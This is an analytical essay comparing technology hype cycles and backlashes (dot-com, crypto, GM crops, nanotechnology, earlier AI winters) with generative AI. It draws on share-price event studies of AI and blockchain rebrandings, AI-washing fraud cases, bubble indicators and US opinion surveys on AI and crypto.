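Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Jackie Fenn, who devised the curve, describing its low point as "a backlash until somebody gets it right, often Apple". By "backlash" she meant customers' impatience, and disappointment mostly took that form in the best-studied technology booms. Investment and attention declined, and hardly anybody protested. The cases differ in how much else was lost.

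van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared three. Internet telephony promised very cheap calls in the 1990s. Gene therapy promised to cure inherited diseases by supplying a working copy of a faulty gene. High-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, are materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures much easier to reach than earlier ones needed, and enthusiasts talked of floating trains and power lines that waste nothing. They found that the pattern of hype varied a great deal from one case to another. How well a field copes with disappointment depends, they argued, on how expectations at different levels interact. A patient's family might lose faith in one trial and still believe in gene therapy, or give up on gene therapy and still want a cure.

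The later histories of the three fields fit this argument fairly well. Gene therapy suffered the worst setback. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and a few years later several children in a French trial developed leukaemia from the treatment. Regulators halted trials and investors left. Researchers still wanted to cure the diseases, so they kept working on safer ways to deliver genes, and the first American approvals came in 2017. Superconductors had no scandal, but the new materials were brittle ceramics that were hard to turn into wire. The grander hopes faded while physicists kept studying the materials. Internet telephony just took longer than expected, and callers now use it all the time, mostly without knowing it.

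Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen, show that the damage can vary widely even within one technology. Hype about stationary fuel cells, which would power buildings, peaked in 2001 and then gave way to clear disappointment. Development continued largely as before because people had lowered their hopes for the product but kept the wider vision that justified it, and because the field by then had institutions that sustained it.

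Hydrogen cars had a harder time. They suffer from what researchers call a waiting game, in which nobody wants to build filling stations until there are cars, or cars until there are filling stations. Bakker and Budde argue in *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) that hype can break this deadlock, since each side starts to move when it expects the other to. Hype about hydrogen set off a race to innovate, along with a rhetorical race to raise expectations. People also tied fuel cells to the dream of a hydrogen economy that would solve both climate change and dependence on oil, so there was a lot to be disappointed about. Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after about ten years of hype, researchers struggled to raise money, especially from private investors, and felt they were suffering for their own earlier overpromising.

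Hydrogen's broken promises mostly hurt the people who had made them, or their colleagues. Few drivers were hurt, because hardly any had bought a hydrogen car. Enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy has come and gone since the early 1970s, so it is hard to say which of its low points was the trough.

Far more people lost money in the dot-com crash. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the index for Nasdaq, the exchange where most American technology companies listed their shares, fell by 78%. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to about six in ten. Fenn (2002), in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, found unusually many technologies in the trough that had come to market during the investment boom and failed to meet expectations. Yet wireless networking was growing faster than ever as its price dropped, and internet telephony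 had started to leave the trough after a long time there.

Many people were angry after the dot-com crash, mostly at the promoters. Investors sued, and in 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had praised shares to win banking business. Few of those investors seem to have wanted to give up email. They had lost money on internet shares, but the internet still worked. Luna holders in 2022 couldn't separate the product from the investment so easily, because the coin was both. This is probably one reason the crypto crashes did so much more harm to the technology's reputation.

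AI has had its own busts. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences, and people involved predicted that machine translation would be largely solved within a few years. In 1966 a US government advisory committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain cut its support too. A second boom, in the 1980s, relied on "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies found them costly to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

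Researchers call these periods "AI winters". The promises had been as large as any made today, but the public took little part in the disappointment. A few funding bodies and companies had paid for the research, and they stopped paying. Most people had never used an AI system and had nothing to boycott. Americans worried enough about automation in the early 1960s for Congress to set up a commission on it in 1964, but hopes for the machines were high at the time. The winters had one lasting effect on language, as many researchers dropped the distrusted label "AI" and continued their work under names such as "machine learning".

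### Opposition that didn't come from disappointment

The Luddites, the standard example of people who hated technology, objected to different things in different places. The attacks began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who already earned their living on knitting frames, a machine an English clergyman had invented in 1589. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap cloth, then cut it up and sewed it into stockings that soon fell apart. These employers also paid less than the customary rates and hired people without proper training. The raiders often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms. The knitters were mostly complaining about the terms on which technology was introduced, and they also strongly disliked particular promoters.

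The croppers of Yorkshire objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with enormous hand shears, a skilled and well-paid job that a shearing frame could do with far fewer people. They knew that their trade could survive only if the frame was kept out. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. Within a generation the trade had all but disappeared, as the croppers had expected. They had opposed the frame because it worked, not because it disappointed them.

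Genetically modified (GM) crops met a different kind of opposition in Europe. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. Later that year American soya arrived in Europe with GM beans mixed in. Much processed food contains soya, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the new beans. By 1999 British supermarkets were competing to remove GM ingredients, including the purée. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few.

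GM crops more or less did what their makers said they would. They resisted insects or tolerated a weedkiller, and farmers across the Americas adopted them quickly. But the benefits went to farmers and seed companies, while shoppers were offered a risk of unknown size and nothing in return. Europeans were much more accepting of GM medicines such as insulin, which benefit the patient directly. This is evidence against a general horror of genetic engineering, and it suggests that people judged GM products by what they stood to gain from them.

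Many accounts also blame distrust left over from "mad cow disease". In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. Official assurances about GM food months later were not very convincing. This distrust must explain some of the opposition in Britain, but it explains less elsewhere. In 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering, more than four years before Austria found its first infected cow. Campaigners there could draw on a strong organic farming movement and a dislike of American agribusiness. A similar check for AI would be to look for places or groups that barely noticed crypto and dislike AI anyway.

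Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of a few millionths of a millimetre, was expected to provoke the next backlash. Both the promises and the fears were enormous. One fear was that tiny self-copying machines would consume the planet and leave "grey goo". Campaigners called for a moratorium in 2003. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a long study of the risks in 2004, partly because people remembered the backlash against GM food. In 2006 a similar backlash seemed about to start in Germany, when about a hundred people reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found no nanoparticles in it, and the scare passed. Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled surveys carried out up to 2009 and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by about three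 to one, and that over 40% were unsure.

It isn't clear why the public never revolted against nanotechnology. Perhaps the early consultation helped. It may have mattered more that nanotechnology reached people as slightly better sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, threatened nobody's job, and had no company like Monsanto for opponents to campaign against. People who predicted a revolt because nanotechnology resembled GM food were wrong, even though that comparison had seemed much closer than the one between AI and crypto does.

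Three cases can't show how often opposition arises without disappointment, and historians remember quarrels better than quiet acceptance. But these cases do show that opposition can be fierce and long-lasting even when a technology works. They seem to differ from the booms that ended in disappointment in who bore the consequences and whether those people had a choice. Investors in hydrogen had chosen to take part and could stop, while the croppers and people buying soya products in 1997 had no such choice.

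### Where generative AI fits

In Gartner's account, generative AI has followed the hype cycle almost exactly, only faster. Gartner placed it directly at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) reported that it was past the peak in 2024 and heading down to the trough by mid-2025. The Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* described the same decline about three years after ChatGPT's launch. Introducing its latest AI chart on 1 October 2026, Gartner (2026) said that investment remained strong but companies were still getting uneven value from AI. It said the main question had moved from whether a company could build with AI to whether it could account for what its AI did and cost.

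The best evidence for the slide comes from the companies buying generative AI. Those Gartner surveyed had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, and fewer than 30% of the managers in charge of AI said their chief executive was happy with the return. Executives may be disappointed that AI has replaced too little work, whereas the graduates who booed in May 2026 may have been unhappy that it could replace so much.

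*Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) looked for signs of declining interest in public data on venture capital, start-up formation, visits to AI websites, Google searches and news coverage around the world. Investment in generative AI had kept growing even as venture funding in general slowed, while media attention had gone up and down. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the paper suggests may have been due to university holidays, and recovered as companies released better models. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez teaches, suggests that constant improvement keeps resetting expectations, so any trough may be shorter or shallower than the curve implies.

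These indicators are good evidence that interest has not collapsed, though the researchers call their work exploratory. They are much weaker evidence that people are content, because news coverage also grows when the news is bad, and visits to a chatbot include those of employees whose managers insist on it. Venture capital measures what investors expect, and it was also plentiful in early 2000. Gartner and Mora-López and colleagues can therefore both be right, since business buyers can be disappointed while use and investment rise. Neither measured hostility, which could grow under either description.

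Truong tried to measure sentiment directly from Twitter posts about ChatGPT and similar products in the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release. Software scored each post from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong interpreted this as the whole hype cycle, from trigger to plateau, and concluded that the data supported the theory.

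That reading is generous, because the average never came near zero and people were only a bit less pleased during the supposed trough of disillusionment than before it. The 100 days also ended in March 2023, just before OpenAI released GPT-4 and in the same year that Gartner placed generative AI at its peak. The curve fits almost anything that rises and then falls if it can take three months or still be incomplete after thirty years.

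Truong's second analysis sorted the posts into 28 emotions. Fear and disgust trended upwards over the period and disappointment very slightly downwards, although Truong describes a public moving from fear to familiarity. These trends would fit the idea that people worry about AI because it works, but they are weak evidence for it because the paper's text and results table disagree in places. For example, confusion rises in one and falls in the other.

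Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi studied the same platform over the first five months and came to the opposite view of the pattern. They read reactions in 200,000 posts, from flat dismissal to evangelism, and found "an unusual event" that didn't follow the usual course of hype, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). They also saw the hype as a way for a very large number of people to learn about a new tool together, in real time. Both studies cover only the opening months, and people who post about a new chatbot in its first weeks are hardly typical of the public, so the findings are weak evidence of the mood in 2026.

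The AI boom most resembles the dot-com years in its spending. Gartner (2026) warned on 14 October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if companies keep building at their current pace, meaning the owners might have to admit their data centres are worth less than they cost. To cover the announced spending and its financing, and earn a 12% return, the owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030. Telecommunications companies invested in a similar way in the late 1990s, laying far more optical cable than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, and others later used the cable cheaply. AI chips go out of date within several years, so a crash might leave less of value behind, although the buildings and power connections would last.

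If that money were lost, the dot-com precedent suggests that people would go on using AI and that shareholders would be furious with the promoters. The precedent is less useful for predicting how everyone else would react, because the internet had few opponents in 1999, while AI already has a great many, and their complaints don't depend on its share prices. Some of them might be relieved to see fewer data centres built. Others would still be competing for jobs with AI software, which would work as well after the crash as before.

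## What share prices, company names and fraud cases show

Share prices record daily how much money people were willing to bet on each boom's promises. In both booms, firms with little connection to the technology added its name to their own, and researchers have measured how much their shares gained.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much an announcement moved a company's share price. Researchers first measure how the share usually moves with the market over an earlier period, often several months. They use this to predict the share's return without the announcement, then subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

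Shares in a hypothetical tea company usually move one and a half times as much as the market. The company then announces that it is now an AI company.

| Day | Market | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| Tuesday | +1.0% | +1.5% | +21.5% | +20.0% |
| Wednesday | −2.0% | −3.0% | −1.0% | +2.0% |

The last column adds up to a cumulative abnormal return of 23% over three days. Wednesday counts as a gain even though the shares fell, because the market also fell that day, and that would normally have pulled them down further.

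A single company is weak evidence, since its shares may have jumped for some other reason. Researchers therefore average over many companies and check whether the result is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce. The method is least reliable for tiny companies, whose share prices are volatile, and these are the companies most likely to rename themselves. It also removes only the movement of the stock market as a whole, so if bitcoin soars in the same week, any effect on the share price remains in the abnormal return.

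### From ".com" to blockchain

In the best-known study of this kind, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) looked at 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The average cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement. It was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and the shares showed no sign of giving the gains back. The paper calls the increase permanent, but Brown (2026) notes that the companies kept their gains only until technology shares collapsed.

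Cooper, Rau and three other researchers reported in 2005 that, after the crash, shares in companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 64% over the 60 days surrounding the announcement. Within about two years, investors had gone from paying extra for the label to rewarding companies for dropping it.

A new name can announce a real change of business, so some of these gains might have been reasonable. But investors also buy companies just because their names sound right. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, gives the example of Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery maker headquartered in New Jersey. Its shares rose 24% in January 2026 because the territory of Greenland was in the news.

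Blockchain produced a smaller version of the ".com" effect. For *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, Cheng, De Franco and colleagues searched the notices of important events that American companies must file with the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their sample was 82 companies that first mentioned blockchain or cryptocurrency between 2009 and mid-2018. They called a company "speculative" if its notice showed no serious commitment to the technology, and "existing" if it had a product or a track record.

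Speculative companies' shares rose over the first seven days and lost most of the gain within 30. Existing companies' shares barely moved, perhaps because investors already knew about their work. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, interprets this as evidence that investors were "at least temporarily fooled". That seems right about the rise, but bitcoin's crash may explain some of the fall. Many of the notices came in the last quarter of 2017, just before the crash, and the researchers found that the companies' shares moved with bitcoin.

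CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* summarises a study by Autore, Clarke and Jiang of 207 American shares, which gained 15% on news of a blockchain investment and lost 10% over the next month. *I Am a Blockchain Too* covers 713 announcements from around the world and finds an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day. The return was higher for speculative announcements than for solid ones.

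The most famous case is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., which became Long Blockchain Corp. in December 2017, while it was still exploring what it might do with the technology. Lamont puts the rise in its share price at almost 300%, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 500%, possibly because one figure uses the closing price and the other the day's high. The blockchain business never started operating. Nasdaq delisted the shares in 2018, and the SEC revoked their registration in 2021. The SEC later accused three people of insider trading around the announcement.

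### What "AI" has been worth

Lamont found 33 companies on major American exchanges that took AI-themed names between the start of 2023 and April 2026, 17 of them in 2025 alone. Many had been in businesses that were fashionable before AI. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI, and BIT Mining became SOLAI. People who suspect that the same promoters moved from crypto to AI are right about these companies, but most of the companies are tiny, and none developed the chatbots people argue about.

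As far as Lamont knew, most of these changes produced no spectacular rise in share price. The exceptions came in April 2026. Allbirds, once a fashionable maker of wool shoes, had agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. It then announced that it would rent out computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Soon afterwards Myseum, which had annual revenue of $550, renamed itself Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%. Brown reported that Allbirds' gains had faded by the end of the month.

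Farran (2026) reports in *AI Rebrands* that at least 28 American companies had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023, and that at their peaks they were worth a combined 106% more than in the week before each made the change. More than half of that gain had since disappeared, and seven of the companies were worth less than before they changed. However, measuring each company at its highest price makes almost any group of volatile shares appear to soar. Farran also doesn't subtract the market's large rise over those years.

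The best recent study examines what larger companies say about AI, rather than what they call themselves. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares "AI talk" with "AI walk" at 721 American companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to mid-2024. AI-washing means falsely claiming or exaggerating the use of AI. Li measured talk by how much executives said about their own AI projects in prepared remarks to investors, using a language model to screen out irrelevant mentions. Li estimated walk, the share of a company's jobs that involved developing AI, from employees' résumés.

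Companies that talk more about AI tend to employ more AI specialists, but mainly because big, well-funded companies do both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, a burst of talk didn't predict more hiring, even two years later. Unlike talk, hiring predicted more AI patents.

Li reports in a poster that an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk, roughly the difference between an average talker and a fairly heavy one, brought an abnormal return of 0.2% over three days. Within a year, that gain had become a loss of 1.9%. The same increase in AI hiring had no immediate effect but came with a gain of 9.3% over the next twelve months. Executives also talked more about AI when their company was about to sell new shares, and investors then responded about seven times as strongly as usual.

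Li's 0.2% isn't directly comparable with the 74% for ".com" names. Adding a few sentences about AI is a much smaller event than changing a company's name, and Li left out companies with fewer than 100 employee profiles, while nearly all of the ".com" companies traded outside the main exchanges. The direction of the results is easier to compare. With both blockchain and AI, investors first responded to vague claims and later changed their minds. With AI, they also seem to have rewarded companies that did AI work, although those companies may have been better run in other ways.

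But when Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Larridin tested several public signs of AI adoption in 2026, none predicted share returns over the following four months, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. Four months may be too short for the gains from hiring to appear. An event study cited by the consultancy Keystone suggests that investors can tell solid claims from empty ones, since companies gained after their first substantive disclosures about AI. In Cheng and colleagues' blockchain study, by contrast, companies with real projects got almost no reaction.

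Exaggeration is common but far from universal. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) classes about 12.4% of quarterly observations of Chinese companies as AI-washing, against roughly 10.8% in Li's American data. These figures depend on how researchers distinguish enthusiasm from pretence. They also tend to include companies that planned to build their own AI but then reasonably decided to buy it instead.

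Companies are still adding "AI" to their names. In Britain, 3,183 new companies with "AI" in their names registered in the first nine months of 2026, and another 250 changed their names to include it (Ingham, 2026, *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026*). Crypto companies behaved differently after their crash. Riot Blockchain, a large bitcoin miner, dropped "Blockchain" from its name and became Riot Platforms in January 2023. If investors had also turned against AI, more companies should be dropping it from their names, as they did with ".com" after 2000. The new AI names suggest that founders still expect the word to help them raise money, even as people boo AI at graduation ceremonies.

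### Fraud cases

Lawyers in American shareholder lawsuits also use event studies, to estimate how far a false statement raised a share price and how much buyers lost when the truth came out. Courts generally don't treat a boast as fraud if it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and they call such boasts "puffery". An executive can probably get away with calling a product revolutionary, but not with saying that a machine takes customers' orders unaided when people in another country are taking them.

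The table compares the main crypto frauds with some of the best-known American cases over AI claims.

| Case | The deception | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneCoin | Sold a "cryptocurrency" that had no real blockchain | About $4 billion from buyers | Co-founder got 20 years in 2023; the other founder is missing |
| TerraUSD and Luna | Hid how the token had recovered its $1 price in 2021 | About $40 billion in losses | Founder Do Kwon got 15 years in 2025 |
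| Celsius | Misled depositors about the safety of its crypto "bank" | About $4.7 billion owed to customers | Founder Alex Mashinsky got 12 years in 2025 |
| FTX | Passed customers' deposits to an affiliated trading firm | More than $8 billion missing | Founder Sam Bankman-Fried got 25 years in 2024 |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Investment advisers claimed to use AI in ways they did not | No large loss alleged | $400,000 in SEC penalties in 2024 |
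| Joonko | Recruitment start-up allegedly lied about its AI and its customers | At least $21 million from investors | Prosecutors charged the founder in 2024 |
| Presto Automation | Said its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | No separate sum alleged | SEC order in 2025, without a fine |
| Nate | Shopping app allegedly used workers in the Philippines in place of AI | More than $42 million from investors | Prosecutors charged the founder in 2025 |

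The sums aren't strictly comparable, since some are deposits and others are falls in market value. But even without TerraUSD, the crypto cases involved more than 200 times as much money as Joonko and Nate together. Most of the money in the crypto cases belonged to customers who had handed it over for safekeeping or bought a token with it. FTX did let people trade coins, but it misused their deposits. In the AI cases, by contrast, companies usually lied about whether their product was automated at all.

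TerraUSD falls somewhere between the two types. When the token slipped below a dollar in May 2021, Kwon told the public that its algorithm had restored the price, but a trading firm had secretly bought the token to prop it up. Nate allegedly did much the same by concealing that hired shoppers did work people thought was automated.

The difference in victims probably matters more for public opinion. FTX and Celsius held ordinary people's savings, and some customers waited years to get any of it back. Those who lost money had an obvious reason to distrust crypto. Nate and Joonko took money from professional investors, and few members of the public had heard of either company. Consumers have been misled about AI too, but the sums have been small. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the "robot lawyer" service DoNotPay pay $193,000. AI-washing therefore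 seems unlikely to be a major cause of the hostility to AI.

It may be too early to compare the totals, however. Large frauds tend to come out when prices fall and people ask for their money back. A list of crypto frauds drawn up in October 2022 would have left out FTX, whose founder was still advising politicians on how to regulate the industry. Robbins LLP (2026), a firm that represents shareholders, expects more AI cases, citing closer questioning of companies by the SEC and formal recommendations from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. The securities lawyer Weiner (2026) agrees in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*. Both have a commercial interest in persuading companies and shareholders of this, although that doesn't make them wrong.

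### What customers were paying for

A fraud case shows that one company lied. Asking who was paying and what they got for it is a more useful way to judge how much substance a whole boom had.

In crypto, customers mostly paid to trade. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, earned most of its revenue from fees on buying and selling. Its revenue dropped from about $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022 because people traded much less after prices fell. Trading volume is a poor measure of use. Traders can sell tokens to themselves to make a market look busy, a practice called wash trading, which was widespread in NFTs. Someone who buys a coin and sells it the next day adds to the volume twice without using it for anything else.

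The main exception is the stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Most successful stablecoins, unlike TerraUSD, hold dollars or government debt in reserve. People use them to send money abroad, hold dollars in countries with weak currencies, and trade other coins. Tether, the largest issuer, reported a profit of about $13 billion for 2024, much of it from interest on its reserves. Crypto did produce a useful and profitable product, but stablecoins are a poor speculative investment because their price is meant to stay fixed.

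AI companies have far more customers who pay to use the product. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. By its own figures, only about one user in eighteen was paying. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026 and at more than $30 billion in April. Companies usually calculate such "run-rate" figures by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so a fast-growing company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue over the past year.

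The companies supplying the equipment earn more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A Shoe Company Rebranded as an AI Firm and the Stock Jumped* (2026) compares Allbirds with Nvidia, which took in $68 billion in the quarter to January 2026, 73% more than a year before. Amazon's cloud computing business was growing by 24% a year. However, Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from its customers' spending on AI. That spending shows that Amazon, Alphabet and others expect to make money from AI, and it will continue for a while even if they are wrong.

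The gap between spending and income is the clearest sign of strain. Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, between $175 billion and $185 billion, much of it for AI. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its revenue was then running at around $20 billion a year. Microsoft's profit in the quarter to September 2025 was $3.1 billion lower because of its share of OpenAI's losses.

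A crypto exchange could lose half its revenue in a year because token prices fell. A fall in AI shares wouldn't by itself stop a law firm from paying for a chatbot its staff use every day. The fall could still raise the firm's costs if the chatbot's maker depends on investors to cover its losses and has to charge more when they stop funding it.

### Whether AI is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its likely earnings can justify, often because they expect to resell it at a higher price. Lamont looks for four signs, which he calls the Four Horsemen: prices that are too high, investors who believe there is a bubble but buy anyway, companies rushing to sell shares, and a surge of new money from the public. He gives the most weight to companies selling shares, because executives know their own companies best and have an incentive to sell more shares when they think the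 price is too high.

In February 2026, Lamont thought that this sign was missing. American companies were still buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares, and few were going public. He told Fortune (2026), "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet." By June, SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in the year, was preparing an enormous share sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Lamont wrote, "the season of chaos is at hand". His alarm is somewhat more credible because he had named the missing sign in advance and had resisted talk of a bubble for months.

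The strongest case that AI is a bubble combines Lamont's test with the companies' finances. The industry is spending several times what its final customers pay, and some of the money circulates among the companies themselves. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier provided part of the customer's money. If lenders and shareholders became less patient, chip orders could fall quickly, and so could the profits that now make Nvidia's share price look reasonable.

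The best reply is that the largest companies have real earnings. *Bubble Watch, Part 3*, from Acadian, the investment firm where Lamont works, responded to newspaper comparisons with 2000 by arguing that today's AI firms resemble neither the fraudulent Enron nor the wildly overpriced Cisco, which made networking equipment for the internet. At its peak in March 2000, Cisco was valued at well over 100 times its annual earnings. In April 2026, Nvidia was worth about $4.8 trillion, roughly 40 times its annual earnings, and more than half of its $216 billion in annual revenue was profit. Nvidia would still have to grow a lot to justify that price, but far less than Cisco would have.

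Neither side can settle the matter with share sales alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors, so the quiet stock market in February was less reassuring than it would have been in 1999. But a company that needs to build data centres or rockets has good reason to sell shares even at a fair price.

The case for a bubble looks strongest for companies that depend on new investment to pay their bills, and weakest for those that can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

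### Why prices miss the public's hostility

Share prices reflect the views of people who trade, weighted by how much money they have. A graduate who booed Eric Schmidt in Arizona had no effect on Nvidia's share price unless she also sold Nvidia shares, which she may never have owned.

Investors and the public can also react in opposite ways to the same news, even when both believe it. If a company announces that AI will let it employ half as many people, its shares may rise because investors expect higher profits, while its employees may be horrified.

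Some share prices reflect a fear that AI will succeed. Keystone attributes sharp movements in software companies' shares mainly to worries about how the companies would compete once their customers had AI, since their current results had changed little. In February 2026, shares in American freight companies fell steeply after a small firm called Algorhythm said its AI could move far more freight without extra staff. Algorhythm had been called The Singing Machine Company until September 2024 and had sold karaoke machines until August 2025. The sellers may well have been too credulous, but they believed the claim and feared for their investments, whereas NFTs had given investors little reason to sell freight shares.

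Crypto prices tracked public feeling somewhat more closely, because so many of the disappointed people owned crypto. But prices didn't reflect the views of people who had never bought a coin and disliked crypto for its scams or its use of electricity. Those views would affect prices only if they led to something that threatened profits, such as a boycott or a refused building permit, and by then people might have been hostile for years.

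## What opinion surveys show

Surveys can show when people turned against a technology. This helps distinguish disappointment, which should follow use, from fear that the technology's promises will come true, which can come before it. The Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans about both AI and crypto since 2021, so its figures are a good place to start.

### When Americans became more worried about AI

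Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for all six years.

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
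|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew ran the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey around the start of August. In between, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Excitement about AI in the press and the markets was close to its peak. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of adults had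 used ChatGPT in 2023, so few people had had much chance to be disappointed by chatbots. Broken promises are therefore a poor explanation for the largest rise in concern on record.

Crypto's disgrace was not enough by itself to make Americans suspicious of AI. In the December 2022 survey, taken a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy and at the end of crypto's worst year, they were hardly more worried about AI than in 2021. Crypto could still have made them quicker to distrust chatbots once they had heard of them. Concern then rose by 16 points among people aged 50 and over, few of whom had ever owned crypto, and by 13 points among those under 30. If the older group did carry over distrust from crypto, most of them must have got it from the news rather than from losing money.

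The national figure barely moved after 2023, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a change of three or four points may be chance, but these changes are much larger.

Fear of job losses probably explains part of the rise in worry about AI among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. However, 72% of people aged 50 to 64 expected the same in 2026, slightly more than in 2024, and they had become less worried about AI. Perhaps many of them expect to retire before it affects them.

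Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports surveys done with Bentley University, shows a different pattern. The share who thought that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as chatbots became familiar, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures start too late to show whether there was a jump before 2023. They do confirm the change among young adults, since the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

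### Most of crypto's doubters had never owned any

The share of Americans who have used crypto stayed small through a boom, a crash and a recovery. The first two columns of figures below come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026). The last column is a direct measure of disappointment, for which Pew asked people who had used crypto how their investments had done. Its figures come from Pew's *46% of Americans who have invested in cryptocurrency say it’s done worse* (2022) and *Majority of Americans aren’t confident in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency* (2024).

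| Survey | Had ever used crypto | Had heard "a lot" about it | Users whose investments did worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 16% | 24% | – |
| July 2022 | 16% | 26% | 46% |
| March 2023 | 17% | 29% | 45% |
| February 2024 | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| January 2026 | 19% | 21% | – |

People had heard the most about crypto in March 2023, four months after FTX failed. This fits well with Shi and Herniman's warning that visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions.

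Many investors were disappointed with crypto, but there weren't enough of them to account for its reputation. In July 2022, 16% of American adults had used crypto, and 46% of those were disappointed, or about 7% of all adults. In February 2024, 63% of all adults had little or no confidence that the ways of investing in, trading or using crypto were safe and reliable. Pew Research Center found that 82% of people who knew of crypto but had never invested in it lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those who had invested. Combined with the number of users, these shares suggest that around nine in ten of the people who lacked confidence had never owned any crypto.

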